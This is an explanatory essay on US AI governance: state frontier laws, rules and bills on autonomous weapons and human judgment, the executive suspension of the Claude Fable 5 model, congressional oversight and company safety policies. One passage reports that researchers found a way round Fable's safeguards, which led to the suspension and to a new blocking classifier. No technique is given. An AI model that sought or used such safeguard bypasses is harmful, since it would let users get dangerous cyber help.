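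Matt Schruers, who heads CCIA, argues that companies need one consistent national standard. His example, reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), is online safety laws that require companies to check users' ages while limiting the personal data they can use to do so. Such laws can conflict, but the frontier AI laws mostly differ in strictness. A developer that reports an incident to New York within 72 hours can send the same facts to California well before its 15-day deadline.

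Fiefia, the Utah Republican, opposes even a temporary freeze on state laws because "three years is a lifetime in AI". A federal floor would let states respond in the meantime, but someone would have to decide which state laws are "more protective". New York's 72-hour deadline is stricter than a 15-day one, for example, but a federal law with a slower deadline might cover many more kinds of incident. Unless Congress specifies how to compare the two, developers and states will probably have to settle this in court.

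## Laws that bind armed forces using AI

The laws on frontier developers mostly do not apply to armed forces. The EU AI Act, for example, excludes AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. This exclusion covers private contractors as well as armies, so a company that writes targeting software only for a defence ministry has no duties under the Act. The exclusion ends if someone uses the same software for civilian or police purposes. According to the Act's preamble, the EU treaties leave national security to the member states, and international law is a more suitable framework for weapons. A European government that wants legal limits on its own army's AI therefore has to pass them itself.

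In the United States the main rule is still a Pentagon directive, though Congress may put parts of it into a statute.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The U.S. Department of Defense directive's requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment" can't mean that a person must approve each strike, because the directive also lets officials approve autonomous weapons. A commander could well satisfy the directive by establishing that the only vehicles in a valley are enemy tanks, setting a weapon to search the valley for 30 minutes and launching it. The commander would have judged the place, the time and the type of target, and the weapon would select the individual tank.

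A weapon also has to finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get more input from the operator. Its controls must show what it is doing and let a trained operator switch functions on and off. The military has to test it in realistic conditions, against an enemy trying to defeat it, and lawyers have to review it. The directive allows some risk of hitting the wrong target, because it requires an "acceptable" level of failure that still lets the mission succeed rather than the lowest possible level.

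Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the military puts them into service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions. The third official is the under secretary for research in the first decision and the under secretary for acquisition in the second. A substantial change to an approved weapon's algorithms, targets or operating environment requires a new review. This is a sensible rule for software, but the department decides which updates count as substantial.

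This review isn't required for semi-autonomous weapons, or for supervised autonomous weapons that defend crewed ships, vehicles or bases against sudden attack, as long as they aim at objects such as missiles and not at people. The deputy defence secretary can also waive the review "in cases of urgent military need". A weapon that gets a waiver must still allow for human judgment, but senior officials don't have to check that it does. The directive sets no time limit on a waiver, and an army at war could call many needs urgent.

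In June the White House ordered an update by 3 September, followed by yearly reviews. By early December the department did not appear to have published a new version, so the 2023 text is still the best public guide to the rules.

### What Congress has already enacted

Existing statutes mostly require the Pentagon to report on autonomous weapons. The fiscal 2025 defence act requires an annual report to Congress, until 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The fiscal 2026 act requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of waivers from its directive on autonomous weapons. These requirements make it harder for the Pentagon to use waivers routinely without Congress noticing, but they don't limit which weapons it can approve. The 2025 act also states a policy on nuclear weapons, but that statement doesn't require the Pentagon to do anything.

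The 2026 act also created an AI Futures Steering Committee, in which senior Pentagon officials will write policy on evaluating and governing advanced AI, according to the Institute for Law & AI. The department must develop a standard way of assessing the AI models it uses. Both provisions leave the content of the policy and the standard to the officials who write them.

### The Senate committee's text

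The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft for fiscal 2027 goes further. Besides making the directive's standard of human judgment law, it would require weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force", the Arms Control Association reports. To make these phrases more concrete, the draft lists what a system must have:

- a way for operators to supervise it, and to intervene or stop it;
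- fail-safes that allow manual control;
- enough information for the people monitoring it;
- records of the data and logic it used to select targets.

The records may be the most useful item, because an investigator who looks into a mistaken strike needs to know what the software recommended, what data it used, and what the operator did next. Without a duty to keep that information, the Pentagon might not have it.

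The committee would also make the directive's review process law, so that a defence secretary could no longer abolish it by reissuing the directive. A central repository would record system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. In the same text, the committee urges the department to "maximize uses" of autonomous systems and AI, so it does not oppose the weapons themselves. Two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, proposed the text, and the Republican majority accepted it into the bill.

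Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) quotes the committee's bill as forbidding the use of AI to apply lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". This ban is much narrower than the headline suggests, because a commander who sends a weapon to search a valley has exercised judgment, so the weapon would probably remain legal. The bill would also forbid the military to use AI to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States.

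The clearest prohibition is the ban on letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons, which members of both US parties sought in 2023. US policy already reserves this decision for the president, so the ban would change little for the armed forces. It would mainly stop a later administration from changing the policy by order. AI could still help to detect an incoming attack, choose targets or advise the president. A false warning from an AI system could therefore contribute to a launch that the ban allows, because a human would have made the decision.

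### Rival bills

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced a bill on 2 June that would also ban using AI for nuclear targeting, but the committee left out that ban. The committee's text is also less specific about domestic surveillance than the proposals from other Democratic senators, including Elissa Slotkin, Mark Kelly and Adam Schiff.

The committee did adopt substantial parts of a bill that Kelly wrote with Representative Suhas Subramanyam. The U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026) defines ultimate human responsibility as a commander's or operator's ability to understand a weapon's situation, supervise or stop the weapon, and ensure it complies with the law. But the design requirements apply only "to the maximum extent practicable", and several apply only "when appropriate given system design". A contractor could therefore design a missile that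 nobody can recall after launch and argue that a stop control isn't appropriate for it.

Kelly's bill is stricter about testing. The Pentagon's testing director would have to certify any weapon able to select and attack targets without human supervision before it entered service. During testing, a team would try to jam or deceive the weapon, and the military would have to retest it after any significant software update. Operators could report doubts about a system without fear of reprisal. The incident repository, modelled on aviation safety reporting, would record cases in which a system picked a target against the commander's intent, even if nobody fired. Such near misses should be far more common than wrongful deaths, so they could reveal a fault sooner.

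U.S. Senator Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* would also apply to semi-autonomous weapons that use AI to recommend or prioritise targets. It would make one "designated commander" accountable for each attack or class of attacks, however much AI contributed, so officers could not blame the software. However, the bill defines that commander as the highest-ranking officer in the chain of command with authority over the weapon. Read literally, this definition could make a general accountable for thousands of strikes that other people approved.

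Schiff's bill would also bar an uncrewed weapon that loses contact with its operator, for example because of jamming, from selecting and attacking targets that an authorised operator had not already chosen. The 2012 version of Directive 3000.09 had a similar rule for semi-autonomous weapons, but the 2023 version omits it.

| | Directive 3000.09 | Senate committee's text | Kelly's bill | Schiff's bill |
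|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons | Autonomous weapons and military AI | Autonomous weapons and military AI | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons that use AI to recommend or attack targets |
| Check before a weapon enters service | Three senior officials, unless an exemption or waiver applies | The directive's review, as a legal duty | Certification by the testing director | Advance review, with exceptions |
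| Records | Technology that staff can audit | Data and logic used to select targets | The same, and what the operator did | The same, and which commander was accountable |

Kelly's provision might do less than its supporters hope. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, write that the provision would block the removal of humans from the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to attacking it. It would prevent the Pentagon from dropping the formal requirement of human responsibility. But a human who only sets the search area and launches the weapon would still be in the kill chain.

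### Where the defence bill stands

The House passed its version of the defence bill by 216 to 212 on 22 July. Earlier that month, senators had voted 50 to 46 in favour of taking up the bill, short of the 60 votes needed. Greenberg Traurig reported in mid-November that staff of the two armed services committees were negotiating a compromise, but Congress had not enacted one by early December. The negotiators also have to choose between the Senate's detailed rules and the House's instruction to the Pentagon to update its own directive.

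Whether the AI rules become law depends mostly on other disputes. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) identifies total defence spending as the hardest point to settle, followed by how Congress should respond to possible renewed military action against Iran. Kelly voted against the committee's bill, even though it included his provision, because of its cost and the president's decision to go to war with Iran.

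If the bill expires on 3 January 2027, Reed could put the same rules into the fiscal 2028 bill, since he is in line to chair the Senate Armed Services Committee in the new Congress. That would delay the rules by about a year, while the Pentagon continued to buy autonomous weapons under its own directive.

### New weapons and a smaller testing office

The Pentagon's 2026 AI strategy calls for an "AI-first" fighting force and for redesigning military work around current AI. The planned Autonomous Warfare Command would give part of this effort its own organisation. According to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command*, Hegseth wants to combine buying weapons with using them and to move "decisions and dollars" closer to frontline units. Frontline troops could then get a faulty drone repaired or replaced sooner. But an organisation that both buys and uses a weapon has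 reasons to overlook its faults, so independent testing matters more.

The president can create the command under existing law and notify Congress within 60 days, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Pentagon Seeks To Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* (2026). Congress may need to approve the special budget and purchasing powers that Hegseth wants for it. The Senate committee's bill would authorise a similar command, but Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* suggests that support for including it in the final defence bill is weak.

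The Pentagon plans to choose a commander for the president to nominate by early January and to establish the command by October 2027. The Senate has to confirm the commander, so the new Democratic majority could delay a vote until the Pentagon promised to keep the directive's review. Such a promise would be easier to obtain than a statute, but a later defence secretary could ignore it.

The Pentagon's budget request would cut funding for the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, by two-thirds. This office checks whether weapons work in realistic conditions, and the Senate committee's text would make it responsible for ensuring that autonomous systems do. With a third of the money, it would have to test fewer weapons, test them less thoroughly or take longer. Kelly's bill would bar uncertified weapons from service, so a shortage of testers would delay weapons and probably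 put pressure on the director to approve them quickly.

The same administration asked for $53.6 billion to expand drone production, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. It requested that money through a separate budget process, and Congress may provide much less. Senate appropriators have proposed $6.2 billion for drones and defences against them, which would still give a shrinking office many more systems to test.

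### Seconds to approve each target

A requirement for human approval may achieve little if the human has no time to think, even though it sounds stricter than a requirement for "appropriate judgment". Witnesses discussed this problem in September 2026 before the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US Congress. "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," said Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, in testimony reported by Military Times. She said AI in Ukraine had shortened some decisions from hours to minutes, and she doubted whether someone supervising several systems could notice a wrong recommendation in time to stop it.

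A rough calculation shows how speed can defeat approval:

wrong strikes per hour = recommendations per hour × share that are wrong × share of errors the operator misses

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI system recommends 60 targets an hour and 5% of them are wrong. A human operator has a minute to review each target and misses 40% of the errors, so there are 60 × 0.05 × 0.4 = 1.2 wrong strikes an hour. If the system recommends 360 targets an hour, the operator has ten seconds for each and might miss 90% of the errors, which would result in 360 × 0.05 × 0.9 = 16.2 wrong strikes an hour. Wrong strikes increase more than thirteenfold when recommendations increase sixfold, even though a human approves every strike.

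A more accurate system could offset much of this. If only 1% of its recommendations were wrong, the fast operator would approve about 3.2 wrong strikes an hour. The total would be higher than in the slow case, but a smaller share of the strikes would be wrong. So a law that only slowed the operator down could do harm if it kept the military using a less accurate system. To know which case it faces, the military has to measure both the system's errors and the operator's ability to catch them.

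The existing rules handle this case badly. Because the operator chooses each target, the directive would treat a weapon used this way as semi-autonomous and exempt it from senior review. Software that only recommends targets to a planner may not count as a weapon system, in which case the directive doesn't apply to it. Kelly's bill also covers other military AI and requires that operators have enough information to understand a system, but it sets no minimum time for using that information. Schiff's bill expressly covers weapons with AI that recommends targets and requires operators to analyse its output, but it's unclear whether a ten-second glance would count as analysis.

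The Lantos commission opened its hearing with a case from Iraq in 2004. Nick Ellison, an Army squad leader, met two young men firing a machine gun from a car in Kirkuk. He made eye contact with one of them, saw panic and told his soldiers to hold fire. The men were celebrating their brother's wedding. A system trained to recognise armed men in vehicles might have recommended them as targets, and an operator looking at a screen would probably have had less information than Ellison did. This is only one case, and soldiers who are present also shoot people by mistake.

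Congress could limit how many recommendations one operator handles in an hour, or set a minimum time for reviewing each one. Either rule would be dangerous for a ship's crew under missile attack, who may have only seconds to respond. This is why the directive exempts certain defensive systems from its review, and why Kelly's bill says it doesn't prohibit weapons that intercept incoming threats under human supervision. A minimum review time makes more sense for planned attacks on buildings than for an attack on a mobile rocket launcher that is about to leave.

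Testing would be more flexible than a fixed time limit. Mysyshyn wants tests to use realistic time pressure and to check whether operators can interrupt a system. The military could, for example, add known errors to the recommendations in an exercise and count how many the operators reject. If operators approved nearly all the errors, commanders would know the approval step was not working. Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace wants similar checks after real operations to see whether AI-assisted systems identified the intended targets.

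### The military case against binding limits

Hegseth justifies the new command by saying "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it", The Straits Times reported. By one estimate, drones account for about 70% of Russian casualties in Ukraine. Both sides there jam radio signals, so a drone that needs constant contact with its operator may be useless when it reaches the front. A rival army that lets its drones choose targets could keep fighting under jamming when an American army that required approval for each target could not.

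This is a serious argument against requiring human approval for every strike, but it is much weaker against the bills in Congress. Even Schiff's rule on lost communications would let a drone finish attacking a target its operator had already chosen. It would stop the drone from finding a new one, which could be a disadvantage against an enemy that moves often. The committee's text bans no type of conventional weapon. It requires means of supervision, records and testing, and its main drawbacks are the money and time these would take.

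Armies also have their own reasons to want reliable weapons. Joseph Chapa, a former military officer who studies military ethics, told the commission that a small change in a statistical AI system's input can produce a very different output. An enemy who discovered such a weakness could exploit it, so a weapon rushed into service without testing might fail when soldiers relied on it. A rival's willingness to field unreliable weapons isn't a good reason to do the same. However, testing can take too long when an enemy changes its tactics every few weeks, which is the best argument for keeping some kind of waiver. Congress could make the waiver expire after a fixed period unless officials completed the review.

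Some opponents of new rules argue that the law of war already covers AI. Whatever weapon an army uses, its commanders must distinguish military targets from civilians, take feasible precautions and avoid attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. Feldstein made a related point to the commission. If commanders decide that a certain level of civilian harm is acceptable, the software works within the limit they set, and a law about AI wouldn't change that limit.

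But the law of war doesn't specify how an army must test software or what records it must keep, and the law is hard to enforce without records. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, a missile hit a primary school in the city of Minab and killed at least 168 people, according to UN and Iranian officials. US military investigators said American forces had probably carried out the strike. More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether AI, including its Maven targeting system, had identified the school as a target. Military Times reports that the Pentagon has not released its findings.

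The technology scholar Kevin Baker blames the attack on old data. The school had once been part of a military compound but was separate from it by 2016. According to O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, Baker wrote that people had failed to update a database and that others had "built a system fast enough to make that failure lethal". If he is right, a rule requiring human approval might not have saved the school, because the person approving the strike could have relied on the same database. A rule requiring the military to check the age of its targeting data would have been more useful.

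The Pentagon already has to report to Congress each year on civilian casualties. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA proposed a small change to the law that would require those reports to state whether AI was involved. The change would not restrict any weapon or reveal anything to an enemy during a battle. However, people would have to investigate each case, and the Pentagon's inspector general found in May that the department's programme for preventing civilian harm had lost staff and the funding for its data system.

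## How agencies and presidents carry out, delay or undo the rules

Federal law requires the Pentagon to run a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which provides analysis and training on preventing harm to civilians. The center is part of a wider programme that had lost staff and the funding for its data system by May 2026. Military Times reports that the programme's senior steering committee had also stopped meeting.

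The law did not prevent this, because Congress can order a department to have an office much more easily than it can make the programme around it work. A centre with a director and a handful of analysts would arguably satisfy a duty to operate one. It would also be hard to find anyone who could sue, since a court would want a plaintiff specifically harmed by the missing staff. The inspector general can publish findings but can't order the department to rehire anyone. Meanwhile, as Amanda Klasing of Amnesty told the Lantos commission, the military has little ability to find out whether AI contributes to wrongful strikes on civilians.

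### From a statute to its effect

Most laws on AI-enabled weapons would depend on an agency in a similar way. The table uses a hypothetical statute as an example, one that requires developers to test whether their models help with biological weapons.

| Step | What has to happen | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Delegation | Congress gives an agency the power to write the details | The statute doesn't make clear who decides what |
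| Rule-writing | The agency proposes a rule, takes public comments and issues a final version | It misses the deadline, as the White House did with DNA screening, or a new president stops the work |
| Money | Congress provides funds in a separate spending law | Congress authorises the work and never pays for it |
| Expert staff | The agency hires people who can design and run the tests | AI companies offer them much higher salaries |
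| Inspection | Officials see the model and the unredacted results | The developer decides what to show them |
| Penalty | The government brings a case and wins it | Officials bring no cases, or the fine is too small to matter |
| Court review | The rule survives a lawsuit | A judge suspends the rule or strikes it down |

If each of the seven steps had an independent 90% chance of success, all seven would succeed only about 48% of the time (0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48). In practice, failures tend to occur together, because an administration that dislikes a law can write the rule slowly, request little money and bring no cases.

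Money doesn't guarantee enforcement either. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs US export controls, wants to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million, according to S&P Global (2026). As of July, it had added no names to its export blacklist since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008.

Some statutes also let the president waive their requirements. Congress passed a long-debated Russia sanctions bill in September 2026, and Trump has already issued a waiver in Russia's favour, according to War on the Rocks.

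### Who decides what a vague law means

In 2024 the Supreme Court changed who decides the meaning of an unclear federal statute. Under a 1984 decision known as *Chevron*, judges had to accept an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute. *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* began when herring fishing companies objected to paying for observers the government wanted on their boats. The statute allowed the government to require observers but did not say who would pay for them in that fishery. The Court overruled *Chevron* and held that judges must decide for themselves what a statute means, though an agency's expertise may still persuade them.

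Suppose Congress banned the release of models with "dangerous biological capabilities" without saying who defines the phrase. An agency might decide the phrase covers any model above a certain score on a virology test. Before 2024, a court would probably have accepted that definition, and the agency could have changed it as models improved. Now a judge would look for the single best meaning of the phrase, and that reading would bind the agency until Congress changed the law. This makes broadly worded statutes harder to keep up to date.

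Congress can avoid much of this problem by saying explicitly that the agency decides. The Senate bill on DNA screening, for example, lets the commerce secretary determine which sequences are dangerous. A court would then mainly check that the secretary had stayed within that power and given sensible reasons. Words such as "appropriate" also give an agency some discretion, so the Pentagon would keep much of its freedom if Congress enacted the standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment".

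At the oral argument, Justice Elena Kagan, who later dissented, used AI as an example of a subject on which Congress can't see far ahead and would want experts to fill the gaps. The majority answered that interpreting statutes is a judge's job and that Congress can delegate when it wants to. This assumes that Congress can pass carefully drafted laws on AI. The decision concerns federal law, so it doesn't affect how California's courts interpret SB 53.

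### An order that lasted less than fifteen months

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI. Its strictest part relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president demand information from industry. Companies training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations had to tell the Commerce Department about the training, their protection of the weights and their safety test results. The order also gave agencies dozens of other tasks, including the work that produced the 2024 framework on DNA screening.

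In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a regulation that would have made these reports quarterly. It had not issued a final version by 20 January 2025, when Trump took office and revoked the order. If it had, the new administration would normally have had to go through the rule-making procedure again to repeal the regulation.

Congress had never voted for the reporting duties, and Trump had campaigned on cancelling them, so it's hard to call the revocation undemocratic. Easy revocation is also useful when an order is bad. But it gave developers, as it had DNA suppliers, little reason to invest in complying. California and New York later used the threshold of 10²⁶ operations in their own laws, which a president can't revoke.

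In May 2025, Trump's officials also rescinded a Biden-era export rule that would have added the weights of advanced models to the list of controlled technology. When they wanted to restrict a model a year later, they could no longer use that rule.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two models built on the same underlying system. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of partners could use it, for defensive cybersecurity. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign national, including the company's own foreign employees, could use either model. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) says the company reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply. Anthropic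 had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it shut both models off for everyone.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the letter using a power under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. BIS can privately inform a company that it now needs a licence for a particular export, and the requirement takes effect immediately, without public comment. The department had used such "is informed" letters fairly regularly to restrict chip exports to China, as Just Security explains. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), this was the first time the government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

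The letter's legal basis was doubtful. It cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses in certain countries, including China and Russia, but restricted every foreigner. It is also unclear whether answering a foreigner's question exports anything. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that users never see the model's weights or code, and that BIS has treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. The department could reply that a foreign competitor can train its own model on Fable's answers to acquire some of its abilities. But the department's rules don't treat sharing a program's machine-readable code with a foreigner inside the United States as an export, even though an engineer can, with much effort, reconstruct the source code from it.

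The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June. The department lifted the controls a week later, which may leave the court with nothing to decide. Even if the case goes ahead, it would be hard to win, because Congress exempted most export-control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute *Loper Bright* was based on. A challenger therefore has to show that the department acted entirely outside its powers or violated the Constitution.

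The government acted after Amazon researchers found a way round Fable's safeguards. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the method made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the method mostly got the model to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also showed how to exploit a vulnerability, but every other model the company tested could do the same. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made a similar point in an open letter. The published evidence favours Anthropic, but much of it comes from Anthropic itself, and the government has not released its assessment.

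Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and users regained access on 1 July. Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers. The company says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also blocks harmless programming requests more often. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes a letter, seen by Reuters, in which Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate on protocols for future models. He added that the department could reimpose the controls.

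Lutnick wrote on X that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5 (NDTV Profit, *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5*, 2026). Neither a statute nor Trump's order of 2 June requires such approval, but after the suspension a company had good reason to treat a government request as mandatory. The same month, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request.

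### Acting within three days

The suspension is also the best example of what executive discretion can do. Commerce cut off a model three days after its release, while the fastest statute on frontier developers took a year. A legislature would have struggled to write a rule for a flaw nobody had found, and officials sometimes have intelligence they can't publish. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". When a member asked how the government could compel the next company to cooperate, he replied that companies now knew BIS had the tools to limit a model's distribution.

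But fast decisions can be wrong or unfair, and this one had few checks. Kessler confirmed that no other department had formally reviewed the letter. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities, and Defense Secretary Hegseth, whose department was already in a dispute with Anthropic, celebrated the decision. Outsiders cannot tell whether officials acted only on the security evidence. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) argues that the government uses blunt tools because it has no standard way to evaluate these risks and no proportionate remedies.

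Congress could pass a law that still lets officials act quickly but adds some checks. The Atlantic Council proposes requiring officials to write a finding of broad, ongoing harm before suspending a widely used model, and to send it to congressional committees within 48 hours. The suspension order would expire after 30 days unless officials renewed it with new evidence. The 30-day limit wouldn't have shortened the Fable suspension, which lasted 18 days. But the written finding might have narrowed or prevented it, because officials would have had to explain what Fable could do that other models couldn't. Anthropic itself says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set by statute.

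### Who can test a model

The quality of a written finding depends on the people who do the tests. In the US government, testing is mainly the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST. CAISI evaluates frontier models under agreements with their developers. According to Anthropic, CAISI researchers tested Fable's safeguards before and after the change and found both versions extremely strong. If that is accurate, the government's own specialists thought well of the safeguards whose weakness had prompted the suspension. CAISI can't restrict a model, and the Atlantic Council described it in July as underfunded and without a confirmed director.

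Its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, also depends on developers' cooperation and can't block a release. It has had more money from the start. Britain gave the taskforce that became the institute £100 million in 2023, while Congress allowed CAISI's predecessor up to $10 million in its first year. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) lists the institute among the organisations that together spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards before launch.

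Trump's June order gives NIST a supporting role. The National Security Agency runs the classified tests that determine which models count as "covered", and it designs the voluntary system for early access with the Treasury and the government's cyber-defence agency. The Atlantic Council would prefer that CAISI lead the evaluations and that BIS restrict a model only after a written finding from CAISI. Companies could then read the criteria and plan accordingly. But they might share less with CAISI if what they disclosed could lead to a shutdown, so under the proposal the duty to undergo review would not depend on what companies volunteer.

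In October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence. Days earlier he had said he would appoint someone to oversee a voluntary safety accord with six technology companies, so overseeing it is presumably part of Clayton's job. A president can create such a force without Congress but can't give it powers that Congress hasn't granted. To stop a model, the force would have to work through an agency with a suitable power, such as the Commerce Department. The next president could also abolish the force.

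### Questions for contractors

Congress can learn about military AI from the companies that build it when the Pentagon won't answer. For example, a committee investigating the strike on the school in Minab could ask the maker of the Maven targeting software what the system had recommended. *Protecting the Executive's Privileges and Enhancing Efficiencies in Federal Contracting*, an order Trump signed on 20 November 2026, makes this harder.

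Under the order, a contractor must immediately tell the White House and its contracting agency about any request from Congress concerning its government work. It must also withhold any communications that either of them considers covered by executive privilege, a president's right to keep some deliberations confidential. Mayer Brown's *President Trump Orders Federal Contractors To Route Congressional Requests* (2026) explains that agencies must consider cancelling the contracts of companies that disobey, or barring them from new ones. The order also covers subcontractors and sets no deadline for officials to review a request. On a narrow reading, the Maven contractor could hand over its own test results, because only communications can be withheld. But a company that depends on Pentagon contracts may still prefer to wait for instructions.

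The White House argues that agencies will stop sharing sensitive information with contractors if they can't trust that it will stay confidential. That concern is reasonable for weapons, although congressional committees have long handled classified material. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, called the order "clearly unconstitutional" in FedScoop's *Government contractors must alert White House of congressional requests, order says*. She also noted that whistleblower law doesn't protect a contractor from losing its contract for complying with a congressional request.

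The order also does not protect a company that obeys it. Crowell & Moring's *New Executive Order* (2026) warns that people who receive a congressional inquiry must appear before Congress to claim a privilege, or risk jail for contempt. Lawsuits could challenge the order for exceeding the procurement statute it relies on, obstructing Congress's subpoenas or violating contractors' free speech, according to the National Law Review's *A Highwire Act* (2026).

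Like a statute, the order depends on officials to carry it out. Moore & Van Allen's *New Executive Order Requires Federal Contractors to Notify the White House* (2026) points out that the order is not self-executing. The White House budget office has to write guidance for the agencies and has no deadline for doing so.

### What Congress can do when an executive refuses

War on the Rocks reports that the administration has refused outright to follow some provisions of the fiscal 2026 defence act, and has said that Congress lacks the authority to limit its power through others. Congress's strongest response is usually to withhold money that officials want. The same act held back a quarter of the defence secretary's travel budget until he gave Congress unedited video of strikes on suspected drug boats. Withholding money works badly when officials are neglecting a duty they dislike. Cutting the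 civilian protection centre's budget, for example, would only weaken it further. The president can also veto a spending bill.

Hearings can bring out facts, as Kessler's did about the Fable letter. Democrats will control the committees from 3 January 2027 and will be able to issue subpoenas. If an official ignores one, Congress can vote to hold them in contempt, but the Justice Department, which answers to the president, decides whether to prosecute. Congress can also sue to enforce the subpoena, but that is slow. A House committee subpoenaed the former White House counsel Don McGahn in April 2019, and he testified in June 2021, after the president he had served left office.

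A 1997 Supreme Court decision usually prevents individual members of Congress from suing just because the executive ignores a law they voted for, though a whole chamber sometimes can. Companies that lose money because of an order have a better chance of being allowed to sue, so courts are more likely to hear from a developer the government has restricted than from people a neglected safety rule was meant to protect. Congress can remove an official through impeachment, but conviction needs 67 votes in the Senate, more than the Democrats will have.

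Congress overcame resistance from the armed services in 1986 when it created the Special Operations Command, which still exists. A new command comes with posts, a budget and officers who have an interest in keeping it. Record-keeping and testing requirements for autonomous weapons give fewer people in the Pentagon a reason to defend them, so they are easier to neglect.

A legislature can also decide in advance what happens if officials do nothing. In 1984 Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency to set standards for treating hazardous waste. If the agency missed its deadlines, a ban on burying the untreated waste would take effect automatically. This gave both the agency and the industry reasons to get the standards finished. The American AI Security Act would instead let a developer release its model if the government's review ran late. An automatic ban would be safer but would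 punish companies for the government's delays.

Congress faces a similar choice about incident reports. Under the AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill described by the office of Rep. Ted Lieu, developers would have seven days to report dangerous capabilities and safety incidents to the Commerce Department, which would then have 48 hours to tell Congress about the most serious ones. An administration that wanted to hide an incident could miss that deadline. Congress could instead require developers to send the most serious reports directly to its committees. Trump's November order would arguably not apply to those reports, because it covers requests from Congress and the developers would be obeying a statute.

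## What companies' own limits can and cannot replace

AI developers already do much of the testing and record-keeping that such statutes would require, under safety policies they wrote themselves. These policies are a form of self-governance, which also includes terms of use and voluntary agreements. Supporters of self-governance argue that companies can restrain dangerous AI sooner and more competently than a legislature.

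### How a safety policy works

A typical policy sets a threshold for a dangerous capability, and the company tests each new model against that threshold. If a model reaches it, the policy requires certain safeguards before release, and sometimes before further training. Executives then decide whether the safeguards are good enough.

The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two thresholds. A "High" model could make existing routes to severe harm easier, so it needs safeguards before release. A "Critical" model could open new routes to severe harm, so it needs safeguards during development as well. A committee of employees advises the company's leaders, who make the decisions.

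OpenAI first applied the higher threshold in 2026. According to Reuters, it said on 7 August that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, was Critical for cyberattacks, and it paused internal work on the model that didn't meet stricter controls. It rated Astra Critical on 1 September and two days later began releasing a version that refuses advanced cyber requests. Only a small group of testers would get the model's full abilities, according to Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). California's SB 53 requires OpenAI to follow its own framework, but OpenAI chose the threshold, ran the tests and judged the safeguards.

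Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to include a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. A new version, in force from 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies more on published plans and risk reports, which inform outsiders but don't prevent the company from developing or releasing a model.

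### Speed, expertise and access

Supporters of self-governance say that companies can act quickly, understand their models best and can see what those models are doing.

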